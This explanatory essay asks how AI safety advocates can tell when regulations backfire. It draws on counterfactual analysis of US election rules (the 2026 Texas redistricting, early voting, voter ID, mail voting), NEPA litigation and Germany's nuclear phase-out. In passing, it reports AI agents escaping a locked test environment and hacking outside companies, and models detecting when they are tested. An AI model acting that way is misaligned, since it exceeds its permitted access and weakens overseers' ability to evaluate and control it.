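# When AI safety advocates misjudge which regulations serve their goals

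## What AI safety advocates want from regulation, and how to tell when they misjudged it

AI safety advocates are people and organisations that support public policy mainly to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. The dangers they name include terrorists building a biological weapon with a model's help, a war between great powers over AI, a dictatorship that AI makes permanent, and the loss of human control over systems more capable than their makers. Advocates support some laws and oppose others based on forecasts of how companies, governments and foreign rivals will act once a law is in force. These forecasts can be slightly wrong, or so wrong that a law leaves its supporters further from their goal than no law would have.

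Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* distinguishes AI safety, which covers long-term worries about hostile superintelligence and alignment (whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers intended), from AI ethics, which covers bias and intellectual property. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* gives a rough picture of the people involved in AI safety, based on 59 attendees of a small 2026 meeting for leaders in the field. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. When the organisers asked which kinds of work most needed more resources, advocacy and policy ranked near the top, and only 15% picked technical safety research. The sample is narrow, however. One commenter estimated that the invited circle represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject,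 and another listed rival clusters around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the campaign group Pause AI, academic machine learning and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### The outcomes advocates are after

Nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe, so advocates target conditions that they believe raise or lower it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI's governance team, Barnett and Scher (2025) list racing and proliferation among the conditions that raise it. In their view, proliferation, the spread of dangerous capability, gives tools to terrorists and rogue states. It also allows more groups to work on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), which makes a coordinated pause harder to arrange.

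Racing means competitive pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might prefer that everyone slow down, but each loses ground if it slows alone. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, applies similar reasoning to states, whose rivalry could lead them to neglect safety.

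Advocates also want more time. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 staff of the leading companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. But extra time helps only if people use it well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning powerful ones. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spend it on alignment. More time and more safety work are therefore separate goals, and a rule can achieve one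 without the other.

Advocates also want regulation to help governments see who is developing AI and how. Many plans for governing AI depend on a government's ability to monitor AI chips, as *The Closing Window* (2026) points out, and the mechanisms for slowing or steering development are largely the same as those for halting it. An advocate may reasonably back a rule that makes no model safer this year because it lets officials see who is training which models.

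### Four instruments

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. They count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips. An export control forbids the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons, or requires a licence for it. The United States uses such controls to limit China's access to advanced AI chips. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), current US policy aims to slow Chinese AI and gain time for the US to advance its own. Supporters who want the controls to improve safety must also assume that the leading country will use some of its lead to proceed more cautiously, or use it to bargain for a joint slowdown.

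A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Developers can estimate the compute of a training run before they start it, and more compute has generally meant more capable models, so a threshold can cover the few models most likely to be dangerous and exempt everyone else. The safety benefit then depends on what the duties require. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that independent testers examine every model above the threshold for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and that the government have the power to block a model that fails.

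A liability rule determines who pays for harm after it has happened. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers. If the hospital can recover its losses from the developer, the developer has a reason to pay for safeguards beforehand, and no official needs to know in advance which safeguards work. A state that relies mainly on liability also has less to do, and may have little direct use for the close monitoring of training runs that *The Closing Window* discusses. But liability requires a court that can trace the harm, a defendant that can pay for it, and someone left alive to sue, so it cannot be enforced after an extinction.

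An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its weights, the numbers that training produces, are public. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. It can do none of this once other people have copies, so supporters of restrictions want to delay, license or forbid the release of the most capable models. Barnett and Scher expect that open release would drastically increase the danger from malicious actors, for instance by helping them develop biological weapons. Not every advocate wants a ban. Anthropic has said that it never sought one, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded.

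### How a weak rule might help

Michael Dickens (2026) gives an unusually plain account of such causal paths in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, a post on a forum that many advocates read. Dickens wants an international ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, and expects lighter rules to help mainly by preparing for stronger action. Their direct effect is small, since mandatory testing has only a small chance of catching a catastrophic fault. But a regulator who already monitors developers or hardware can enforce a stricter law later. If companies must publish test results and whistleblowers have legal protection, the public is more likely to hear of a frightening incident, and governments are more likely to act on it. A small law might also make politicians more willing to pass a large one, or it might leave them feeling that they had dealt with the matter.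 Dickens looked for evidence on this and found it inconclusive.

For particular policies, Dickens writes each path as a chain of arrows, which makes the weak links easy to find. Security rules for model weights would stop rivals from catching up by theft, reducing competitive pressure and making a slowdown easier to coordinate. They would also keep the weights from criminals, but the best current security cannot keep out sophisticated thieves. A public standards body would give companies good practice to copy and would settle who oversees them. Tests for dangerous capabilities would inform officials and could later trigger a shutdown rule, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A duty to publish safety frameworks exposes companies to pressure, but may also lead them to publish ineffective ones. The chain for advance disclosure of large training runs ends in two question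 marks, because Dickens could not work out what disclosure achieves without a restriction to follow it.

Export controls come out best, as "the closest thing to free win", and Dickens gives two reasons. Fewer chips abroad means less proliferation, which reduces competitive pressure and so makes a pause easier. Slower development abroad also leaves more years for safety work. Safety advocates and people who want faster AI both like the controls, and chipmakers are the only powerful group against them.

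These last points show that controls are politically easy to support, not that they work. Dickens does raise the objection that controls push other countries to build their own chip industries and so worsen the race, but dismisses it with the rule of thumb that "making things harder does not make things easier." That is too quick, because a control that makes chips harder to buy this year can also give a government a reason to pay for domestic factories that would not otherwise exist in ten years. Whether China has responded this way is an empirical question. Dickens also concedes in a footnote that American AI companies mostly feel pressure from one another, which export controls do not affect, and this breaks a middle step in the first chain of reasoning.

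### Five ways a policy can turn out

The effect of a policy is the outcome with the policy minus the outcome without it, on the same measure and at the same date:

effect = outcome with the policy − outcome without the policy

The subtracted term is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the policy. Nobody can observe it, so analysts estimate it from similar places that lacked the policy or from earlier trends. Much of the disagreement about whether a law worked is disagreement about this estimate.

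In a hypothetical case, a country passes a law requiring cloud companies to check the identity of anyone who rents a large amount of compute and allowing a ministry to turn customers away. Supporters want to limit the number of unvetted groups that can train a model able to coach an amateur through making a pathogen. Five such groups exist when the law passes. Supporters estimate that there would be 40 in three years without the law and forecast 10 with it, an effect of −30. This example assumes that their estimate of 40 is correct.

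| Result | Definition | Groups after three years | Effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The policy helps the goal at least as much as supporters forecast | 10 | −30 | Most of the groups cannot find compute elsewhere and give up |
| Shortfall | It helps, but by less than they forecast | 28 | −12 | Many groups split their orders into small accounts that escape the check |
| No effect | The outcome is what it would have been anyway | 40 | 0 | The groups rent the same machines abroad |
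| Reversal | The outcome is worse for the supporters' own goal than no policy | 55 | +15 | Foreign cloud firms expand to serve the refused customers, cut prices and attract new groups |
| Repurposing | Someone uses the legal power for ends its supporters did not intend | Any number | Any | The ministry cuts off an opposition newspaper |

Repurposing is different because it depends on how officials used the power, regardless of the number of groups. Officials could use the law to silence the newspaper in the same year that it held the number of groups to 10.

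Even the success in the top row would look bad to anyone who compared before with after, since the number of dangerous groups doubled from five to 10. Whether the law counts as a success depends on the estimate of how many groups there would have been without it. If that estimate were eight, the 10 groups would be a reversal, even though the observable facts would be the same.

Advocates have warned that policies they favor could produce reversals. *We're Not Ready*, an older post on the idea of a pause, raised the possibility that a campaign for a full stop might win only a partial one, such as a temporary ban on large training runs that left developers free to improve their algorithms and stockpile hardware. When the ban ended, progress could be much faster than if there had been no ban, and the international race fiercer. Amodei has seen a milder problem with Anthropic's voluntary safety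 policy. When a rigid list of requirements is fixed in advance, items that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while the list omits some of the largest risks. Writing such a list into law would produce a shortfall at best.

None of the five labels tells us whether a policy was worth having. A law can succeed by its supporters' own measure and still do more harm than good, and Dickens counts the loss of useful technology as a real downside of slower AI.

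### What a forecast has to name

Hardly any event could refute the claim "Chip controls will slow Chinese AI," because it doesn't specify a measure, a date, a comparison or a goal. The number of advanced chips in China, the scores of the best Chinese model and the number of months that model trails the best American one can all move in different directions. The date matters because a control might work for three years and then become less effective as domestic factories open. Without a stated comparison, a supporter can point to what China would have built without controls, while an opponent points to what China has built since. Slower Chinese progress improves safety only through some further step, and a person who leaves that step out can claim success when the American lead grows without making anyone safer.

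A testable version of the claim might be that at the end of 2028 the best Chinese model will trail the best American one by at least 12 months on a named index, that the gap would have been six months or less without export controls, and that American developers will have used the extra time to lengthen safety testing before release. People could still dispute the six-month estimate, but they would be disputing a specific number.

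Critics of regulation should be equally precise. Chatham House predicts that export controls alone "will largely fail" to slow Chinese AI and buy the US time, but doesn't say what length of delay would count as failure, or by when. Amodei, who supports the controls, says they are a major contributor to the American lead, but gives no estimate of what the lead would be without them. He also heads a company that competes with Chinese developers.

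Opposing a bill also relies on a forecast. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the law professor Peter Salib (2025) was puzzled by writers who agree that AI could soon kill thousands or millions of people and that this calls for targeted rules, yet oppose each actual bill that contains some. Their position makes sense only if they expect a better bill to follow or expect the current one to do harm, and either expectation can be as wrong as a supporter's.

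### One result, several verdicts

Advocates have different goals. Barnett and Scher want the world to build the capacity for a global halt on frontier AI and eventually to use it. They think a US government project to win the race would carry high risks of loss of control, war and lasting tyranny. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, insists that authoritarian states must not win the race, and wants to slow the pace while keeping export controls. Ziegler, in *AlesZiegler's Quick takes*, wants an immediate international pause and would ease chip controls to help achieve it, because rivalry between the US and China is plausibly the strongest pressure against pausing. People who work on export policy have replied that a cooperative pause requires leverage, which the controls provide.

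Suppose controls leave China a year further behind but also leave the two governments less willing to talk. That is probably a success by Amodei's standard, but it is a setback by Ziegler's. By Barnett and Scher's standard, the result depends on whether the extra year brought a halt any closer.

Misjudgments are harder to identify when advocates argue from goals they do not hold. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, a post attacking a loosening of chip policy, the blogger Zvi (2025) wrote that if the government's priority is winning the race, it should at least try to win. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was a bizarre thing to claim and an example of a common mistake in the safety community. Such an argument may persuade an official who cares about winning, but we can't tell from it what result the advocate would accept as failure, and an advocate who has never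 named one can call almost any outcome a success. The fair way to judge an advocate's forecast is against the goal they stated before the result was known.

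## Comparing outcomes with what would have happened anyway: the case of election rules

Political parties can predict the effects of election rules more easily than AI safety advocates can predict the effects of AI regulations. A party wants votes and seats, officials count both at every election, and many of the people who write election rules have spent their careers studying voters. American states also change their rules at different times, so researchers can compare places that have a rule with similar places that don't. Advocates who hope to lower the chance of a catastrophe have none of these advantages, so they have little reason to expect to predict better than parties do.

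Political parties have a poor record of judging which election rules help them, though not as poor as news coverage suggests. Each party has fought hard for rules that did almost nothing for it and against rules that would have done it almost no harm. Rules that hurt the party backing them seem to be rarer, and in some of the best-known examples, the harm turned out to be smaller when someone checked.

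### The Texas map

US states normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In 2025 President Trump pressed Texas Republicans to redraw the state's districts early and in their own party's favour, a practice known as gerrymandering. *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026) quotes his forecast: "Just a very simple redrawing, we pick up five seats." The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Republicans hoped to hold 30 of the state's 38 seats, up from 25.

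A gerrymander usually works by moving a party's voters out of districts that it wins easily and into districts that it narrowly loses. If the party overdoes this, it has thin margins everywhere, and in a bad year it can lose seats that the old lines would have protected. Americans call a map that backfires like this a dummymander. When Texas legislators published their proposed map, the elections newsletter The Downballot judged that it looked nothing like a dummymander (*Texas Republicans pass new gerrymander targeting five House Democrats*).

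The November 2026 elections went very badly for Republicans. Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives, their highest total since 2008. In Texas, Republicans won only one of the five seats they had targeted, the 32nd district, and lost two they already held, the 15th and the 23rd. Hammann and Birenbaum (2026) reported the result the next day under the headline *Texas Republicans’ gerrymander backfires as Democrats gain ground in U.S. House delegation*. Bisognano (2026), who runs a Democratic group that had spent the year fighting the new maps, called the national gerrymandering effort an "utter and complete failure" in *Election Shows that Democrats Destroyed Trump’s Gerrymandering Scheme*.

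The word "backfire" rests on this subtraction:

change since the last election = 24 seats − 25 seats = −1

The 25 is what the old map produced with the voters of 2024, when Trump carried Texas comfortably. The effect of the new map depends on what the old one would have produced with the voters of 2026. *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?* (Trende 2026), a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, offers a simple way to estimate that number. Trende compared the margin between the parties in each new district in 2026 with the presidential margin there in 2024, and took the median difference as the state's swing. Trende then applied that swing to the 2024 presidential margin in each old district and counted the seats each party would have won.

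All five target seats already belonged to Democrats, who would have kept them on the old lines. The redraw had not weakened the 15th or the 23rd, so the Republicans there would probably have lost anyway. That takes the old map from 25 Republican seats down to 23:

effect of the new map = 24 seats − 23 seats = +1

Republicans forecast that the map would gain them five seats, but it gained them about one. Their state delegation still shrank because voters turned against the party, though it would have shrunk slightly more without the map.

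Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, an analysis for the election-news site Votebeat, supports the same conclusion. Rakich compared the results with what the 2024 maps would have produced and concluded that Republicans won several more House seats nationally than they otherwise would have, with Texas and Florida among the states where redrawing helped. Before the election, Inside Elections' *Could Democrats Break the Texas Gerrymander?* calculated that Democrats could at best gain a net one seat on the new map and two on the old. Democrats did gain a net one seat on the new map, though through a different set of districts than in that calculation, and Trende estimates that they would have gained two on the old map.

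An effect of one seat is fragile. If the Republican in either the 15th or the 23rd would have survived on the old lines, the effect falls to zero, and if both would have, the map was a reversal after all. Trende notes that a uniform swing could mislead because redrawing puts incumbents in front of voters who don't know them and can change who runs against them. Votes were also still being counted at the time. Still, the exercise shows that a net loss of one seat since 2024 is not evidence of a backfire.

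### North Carolina and the states that answered

North Carolina looks far worse for the mapmakers. Republicans held 10 of its 14 seats and redrew the lines to win an eleventh, but early counts gave them four. Political Wire's *What the GOP Gerrymandering Backfire Means for 2028* (2026) quotes CNN's Aaron Blake, who blamed the new map for spreading Republican voters too thinly across districts and letting Democrats flip at least half a dozen seats.

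Trende's swing for North Carolina was about 17.4 points, so a district that Trump had carried by 15 points would have gone Democratic by 2.4. Many Republican seats on the old map were also within that range, because it too was a Republican gerrymander. Applying the swing to the old lines also leaves Republicans with four seats, which implies that the redraw had no effect. Others see a small loss. Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis that names North Carolina as the one state where the effort seems to have backfired, "if only barely", and Rakich calls the map "maybe a dummymander". North Carolina is therefore the most likely case of redistricting backfiring, but the disputed effect is probably about one seat, and the swing explains most of Blake's half-dozen seats.

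The Texas map also led California's Democrats to draw a gerrymander of their own, aimed at five Republican seats. They won all five, by the count in *Who won the redistricting war?* (Oppenheim, 2026). Anyone judging the Texas decision by the party's national total has to include the seats Republicans lost because of California's response. That loss also has to be measured against what would have happened under California's old map. Republicans seem to have kept four seats there, and Trende estimates that they would have kept five, or perhaps four, under the old lines.

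In Utah, Democrats may have hurt themselves. A judge struck down the state's Republican map and imposed one that packed Democratic voters into a single Salt Lake City district. Bisognano counts this as a victory worth one seat, and Democrats won that seat. But Utah swung so far toward Democrats in 2026 that, under the old map, which spread Democratic voters across the state, as many as three Republicans could have lost.

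| State | Republican seats before | What the map's supporters expected | Result in 2026 | Estimate for the old map in 2026 | Effect on Republican seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 25 | 30 | 24 | 23 | +1 |
| North Carolina | 10 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| California | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 or 5 | 0 or −1 |
| Utah | 4 | 3 | 3 | perhaps 1 | perhaps +2 |

Trende made the estimates for the old maps, and another analyst's could differ by a seat in most cases, but the change since 2024 still differs greatly from the effect in every row. A reader who compared only the second and fourth columns would conclude that North Carolina's map was a disaster and that Utah's court case was a Democratic win, but the evidence supports neither claim.

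The effect of gerrymandering also depends on the baseline. The Times estimated that if nonpartisan methods had produced every map in the country, Democrats would have won nearly 20 more districts in Texas, Florida and Georgia alone. Gerrymandering as a whole therefore helped Republicans a great deal in 2026, even though they gained little from the latest round compared with what they would have won without the new maps.

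### Why the forecast missed

Rodden's *Did Mid-Decade Redistricting Make Congressional Districts Less Competitive?* explains that Republican mapmakers, and the newspapers that rated their work, treated the 2024 presidential vote as a guide to later elections. By that standard, Texas Republicans gained five safe seats and the number of competitive seats fell from two to zero. Meanwhile, bettors and Democratic strategists were treating several of the "safe" seats as competitive.

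The assumption was shakiest in South Texas. According to Brookings, Latino Texans had usually voted about 60–40 for Democrats before 2024, when Trump won them 55–44. The new districts would work as planned only if Republican candidates for Congress could match his result. Brookings warned against assuming they would, and expected the plan to fall short of five seats. The incumbent Democrat in the redrawn 34th district won by almost 16 points, and the one in the 28th by 36. *How Latino voters in South Texas turned a GOP redistricting strategy upside* (Gray, 2026) reported that a Tejano singer beat the Republicans in another South Texas district, which Trump had carried by 18 points.

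The number of seats Trump had named turned out to be about four too high. After the election, the man who drew the map described his aim more modestly, telling Birenbaum (2026), in *How Texas Republicans’ redistricting bet on Latino voters came up short*, that he had wanted seats "winnable under the right circumstances".

Observers did no better at judging the maps during the fight. In April 2026, after a vote in Virginia, Axios' *Trump's redistricting war leaves Republicans worse off* (2026) reported that Republicans were favoured in fewer seats than they would have been without the fight. Later that month the Supreme Court weakened the Voting Rights Act, which had limited how states could divide up minority voters, and several more Republican states redrew their lines. By June, Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) reported the opposite. Democrats would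 have to beat Kamala Harris's 2024 margins by 4.9 points to take the House, up from 3.1 before. The talk of a backfire came in November, and the analyses that rejected it followed within days.

The June calculation was probably right, but the tilt it measured didn't change which party won the House. A tilt of nearly two points can decide control in a close year, which is what Republicans were preparing for, but in a landslide it decides only a handful of seats. Democrats would still have had a comfortable majority if Republicans had won every district they targeted. Predicting a rule's effect therefore also requires predicting the conditions in which it will operate, and the mapmakers got the conditions wrong. Trende adds that these maps will outlast one election and may perform better in 2028 or 2030, so even the judgment that they fell short is provisional.

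### Early voting

District maps change which votes are counted together. Most other election rules are supposed to work by changing who votes, and researchers have many more cases of these to study. Politicians of both parties have tended to assume that easier voting raises turnout and that higher turnout helps Democrats. After Barack Obama's re-election in 2012, the Republican National Committee credited the Democrats with getting many of their supporters to vote early.

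Four political scientists produced the best-known challenge to this belief. In *Election Laws, Mobilization, and Turnout* (2014), they studied the 2004 and 2008 presidential elections and reported that places with early voting but no other reforms had lower turnout. In *The Complicated Partisan Effects of State Election Laws* (2017), Burden, Canon and colleagues used county results from 2004, 2008 and 2012 to study which party benefits from such laws. They found that early voting on its own raised the Republican vote by about six percentage points, and that letting people register on election day helped Democrats by a similar amount.

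Their explanation separates a law's direct effect on voters from its indirect effect on campaigns. Early voting is a convenience for people who are already registered, who are on average older, whiter and richer, and likely to vote anyway. It also weakens campaigns' final push to get everyone else to the polls. If half the electorate has voted by the last day, an advertisement that day costs twice as much for each voter it can still influence, so parties spend their money elsewhere and less committed voters stay at home. Election-day registration has the opposite effect because it gives campaigns a reason to seek new voters until the polls close.

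If the six-point effect were real, early voting would hurt Democrats enough to decide most competitive states. The number comes from comparing counties that had early voting with counties that didn't. Those counties also differ in many other ways, and a statistical model can adjust only for the differences somebody has measured. The 2017 paper also included a stronger test, known as difference-in-differences, which measures whether the Democratic vote fell more in places that adopted early voting than elsewhere over the same years.

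James MacKinnon and Matthew Webb found two errors in that test while reworking part of the analysis for an article on the pitfalls of clustered data. Early voting was miscoded for 2008 to 2012, and the uncertainty calculations grouped the counties wrongly. Burden, Canon and colleagues published a correction in 2018, *Corrigendum to “The Complicated Partisan Effects of State Election Laws”*, and said their other analyses were unaffected. In the corrected table, the four estimates for early voting range from a Democratic loss of 0.34 points to a gain of 0.49, and none is marked as statistically significant.

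Another row of the same table gives reason to distrust the method's precision. With controls for population and income, laws barring former felons from voting appear to have hurt Democrats by 1.69 points between 2004 and 2008 and helped them by 1.17 points between 2008 and 2012. The table marks both results as highly significant. It is hard to see why the same kind of law would do both. A more likely explanation is that the table's margins of error are too small. They are calculated as if each of the 3,112 counties had made its own decision, but states make these laws, so the data contain at most a few dozen independent decisions. The team's summary for a general audience, published after the correction, still gives the six-point figure.

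Ethan Kaplan and Haishan Yuan (2020) made a cleaner comparison in *Early Voting Laws, Voter Turnout, and Partisan Vote Composition*. A 2010 law made early voting uniform across Ohio, which forced some counties to add days and others to cut them. Kaplan and Yuan compared registered voters within the same two-by-two-mile square but on different sides of a county line, so the voters were alike in most respects except the number of days they could vote. Each extra day of early voting raised turnout by 0.22 percentage points, with larger effects among Democrats and independents than among Republicans.

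In Ohio, then, the conventional belief was right about the direction of the effect. This doesn't quite refute the earlier work, because the evidence covers only one state, and adding days to an existing system differs from introducing early voting where there was none. But the design is much better than in the earlier work, and the effect it found is modest. Ten extra days would raise turnout by about two points, and since the additional voters come from both parties, the margin between them would change by less than that.

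### Voter ID and voting by mail

Republicans passed most of the American laws that require voters to show identification, and Democrats fought them because they believed the laws would keep Democratic voters at home. In *Who benefits from voter identification laws?*, Jeffrey Harden and Alejandra Campos (2023) used the fact that states adopted these laws at different times to estimate how they affected each party's candidates in state and federal elections from 2003 to 2020. On average, the laws made a negligible difference. The earliest ones gave Democrats an advantage, which faded to almost nothing after 2012.

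That was a temporary reversal for the Republicans who passed those first laws. Harden and Campos suggest that ID requirements mobilise supporters of both parties, and that this offsets any direct effect of the laws. The later near-zero result also fits the corrected table from Burden and colleagues, where none of the estimates for ID requirements is significant.

Universal voting by mail, in which the state posts a ballot to every registered voter, became just as partisan an issue during the 2020 pandemic. *Universal vote-by-mail has no impact on partisan turnout or vote share* (Daniel Thompson, Jennifer Wu and colleagues, 2020) used an unusually good natural experiment to measure its effects. California, Utah and Washington introduced the system county by county over many years, so the paper could compare counties that had switched with counties in the same state that had not yet done so.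 Turnout rose by around two percentage points, but neither party's share of turnout or of the vote changed detectably. Republicans who feared the system and Democrats who hoped to gain from it were both mistaken, at least for elections in ordinary times.

### Why most of these rules barely change who wins

Justin Grimmer and Eitan Hersh (2024) explain the pattern with simple arithmetic in *How Election Rules Affect Who Wins*. A rule that works through turnout shifts the margin between the parties by the product of three quantities: the share of voters it affects, how much it changes their turnout, and how unevenly those voters split between the parties.

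Take an invented ID law that applies pressure to 5% of the people who would otherwise vote. It deters one in ten of them, and the group prefers Democrats by 60 to 40, a gap of 20 points:

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points

In this example, half a percent of the electorate loses its vote, which is a serious wrong to those people, but the margin moves by a tenth of a point. People arguing about politics tend to focus on one of the three numbers, usually the lopsidedness, and ignore how small the other two are.

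Grimmer and Hersh also argue that a backlash can't account for the small effects, disagreeing with Harden and Campos. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from election results alone, since a law that deters some voters and angers an equal number into voting leaves the same totals as a law that does nothing. If the effect is small because few people are affected, it should stay small, but if anger is offsetting deterrence, the effect could grow once the anger fades. The explanation that few people are affected seems safer for most laws, because it applies whether or not anybody mobilises, but it doesn't easily explain why the first ID laws favoured Democrats.

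Gerrymandering is an exception to this arithmetic because a new map affects every voter in a district at once and changes the result without changing anybody's behaviour. That is presumably why the mapmakers could hope to gain several seats, while the other rules can hardly shift the vote by a point.

The election evidence suggests initially expecting a proposed AI rule to have a small effect. The most common finding here is "no measurable effect", which is a weaker claim than "no effect". Two of the corrected estimates for early voting have standard errors of about 1.5 points, so the data could not rule out a shift big enough to decide a close election. A small average effect for voting laws also doesn't imply a small effect for AI rules. A handful of companies train the most capable models, so a rule aimed at them could cover most of the activity that worries advocates, whereas an ID law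 might affect one voter in twenty. The AI rule's effect would then depend much more on how far it changed those companies' conduct.

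## Finding precedents: regulations that worked against their supporters' aims

Election rules usually fall short of their backers' aims rather than work against them. Critics of AI regulation tend to cite other precedents, often environmental law. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) warned that even very successful lobbying for AI safety could produce the opposite of what advocates want, because something similar happened to the American environmental movement.

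Tabarrok argues that politicians have little reason to weigh the harm from an AI catastrophe, because most of it would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election. They have strong reasons to want military AI and to protect well-organised groups such as copyright holders. Safety advocates have to work against these incentives, and Tabarrok takes the environmental movement of the 1970s as a reasonable upper bound on how well they could do. That movement won some of the most powerful regulations ever passed, which now obstruct the wind and solar farms that would cut carbon emissions. Many proposals for AI would require state permits for models, much as construction projects need them, so Tabarrok expects these regulations to work against their supporters' aims too.

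The argument holds only if the environmental case is as bad as Tabarrok describes and is also typical. Economists have studied several other laws reputed to have backfired, and the evidence that they did is much stronger for some than for others.

### Environmental review and clean energy

President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on 1 January 1970. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before they build, fund or approve it. The most detailed kind of study is an environmental impact statement. Opponents who think a statement is inadequate can sue, and a court can halt the project until the agency fixes the statement.

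Supporters of NEPA expected it to help agencies make better-informed decisions, but they did not foresee the volume of lawsuits. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) reports that legislators debating the bill never mentioned that courts might review the studies, and barely discussed what a "statement" should contain. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 statements, most shorter than 15 pages. The courts then built up the requirements case by case. A congressional staffer later said the law would not have passed if Congress had understood what it would do.

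Bennon and Wilson tracked 355 large transport and energy projects for which agencies completed an environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued over 28% of them. Solar projects had the highest rate of any major sector, with lawsuits over nearly two-thirds, compared with 50% of pipelines, 38% of wind farms and 31% of transmission lines. *Environmental Litigation on Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, another account of the same data, reports that light rail drew lawsuits at nearly twice the rate of new highways.

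These figures cover only projects that needed a full federal impact statement. *How Long Does It Take?*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, found that solar farms that went through NEPA review supplied only about 10% of the solar capacity added from 2010 to 2023. For wind the share was 3.7%. Agencies took 27 months on average to finish an impact statement for a solar project and 45 for a wind project, compared with 54 for projects of all kinds. The small shares could mean that the law hardly matters, or that developers go to some trouble to avoid it by building on private land. The institute counted only projects that completed their reviews, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

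Its companion report on lawsuits, Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, found that lawsuits challenged 12 of 32 solar projects and 8 of 16 wind projects with completed impact statements. Local environmental groups and Native American tribes brought the most challenges. The government and the developers mostly won, but the lawsuits helped to end three projects and seriously delayed six more. Many of the solar cases followed a rush of approvals in 2010 and 2011, which probably explains why Bennon and Wilson, whose data stop in 2018, found a higher rate of litigation.

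*Permitting, Litigation Risk, and Energy Infrastructure Investment* (Liu, 2025) comes closest to a causal estimate. Past lawsuits in an area reduced renewable developers' rate of entry by 4%, while binding court precedents, which make the rules clearer, raised it by 9%. The estimates cover every kind of environmental and land-use permit, not NEPA alone. In Liu's model, local zoning costs a developer more than three times as much as a history of litigation does.

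Tabarrok's claim that officials can use NEPA for other ends has better support. *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum's DOI* (Gerard, 2026) describes how the Interior Department sped up reviews for an oil lease in Alaska and a mine in Nevada while wind and solar approvals stalled. A departmental memo listed 69 wind and solar items that needed the secretary's personal approval, including draft and final environmental reviews, according to E&E News' *Interior directive*. NEPA doesn't authorize anyone to refuse a project, but Institute for Progress' *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy* points out that political appointees can delay one for years by shelving a review or asking for more study. A judge blocked the memo in April 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Judge Shouldn't Decide Interior's Permitting Rules, Burgum Says* (2026) reported that the department would appeal. Officials did repurpose NEPA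 here, but the memo reached well beyond NEPA, and an administration hostile to wind power might have stalled projects without the law.

Whether NEPA also worked against its supporters' aims depends on which aim is considered and on the law's net effect on carbon emissions, which none of this research calculates. Tabarrok overstates the case when he writes that the law exempts oil and gas but not solar or wind. Several federal agencies have exclusions for certain solar and wind projects, and half the pipelines in Bennon and Wilson's data faced lawsuits. Because NEPA slows both pipelines and solar farms, it could raise or lower emissions on balance. It may also have prevented a good deal of local damage, which Bennon and Wilson say is hard to measure. *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles* (Lavelle and Gearino, 2026) reports that when senators of both parties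 proposed faster reviews in autumn 2026, clean-energy advocates thought the changes crucial, while some environmentalists were sceptical.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany decided to close all 17 of its nuclear power stations by 2022. Supporters wanted to remove the risk of a similar accident, and many also expected the closures to help renewable energy. Grist's *Why Germany had to phase out nuclear to build its renewables* (2011) quoted a reader who argued that nuclear power would "block the development of alternatives" if it stayed.

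*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) used hourly power station records and a machine-learning model to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal power and net electricity imports replaced most of the lost output. It estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from burning more coal killed people. An earlier version of the study estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year. The paper concluded that a government would have to overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident considerably to think the closures worthwhile.

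Defenders of the policy reply that Germany burned less coal after 2011. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) call the usual story misleading, because coal power, nuclear power and emissions all fell. This argument compares Germany with its own past, as the first reports on the Texas map mistakenly did with Texas. Renewable output did grow by more than nuclear output fell. But Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* reports the researchers' estimate that Germany would have burned a third less coal for electricity if the reactors had kept running while renewables grew.

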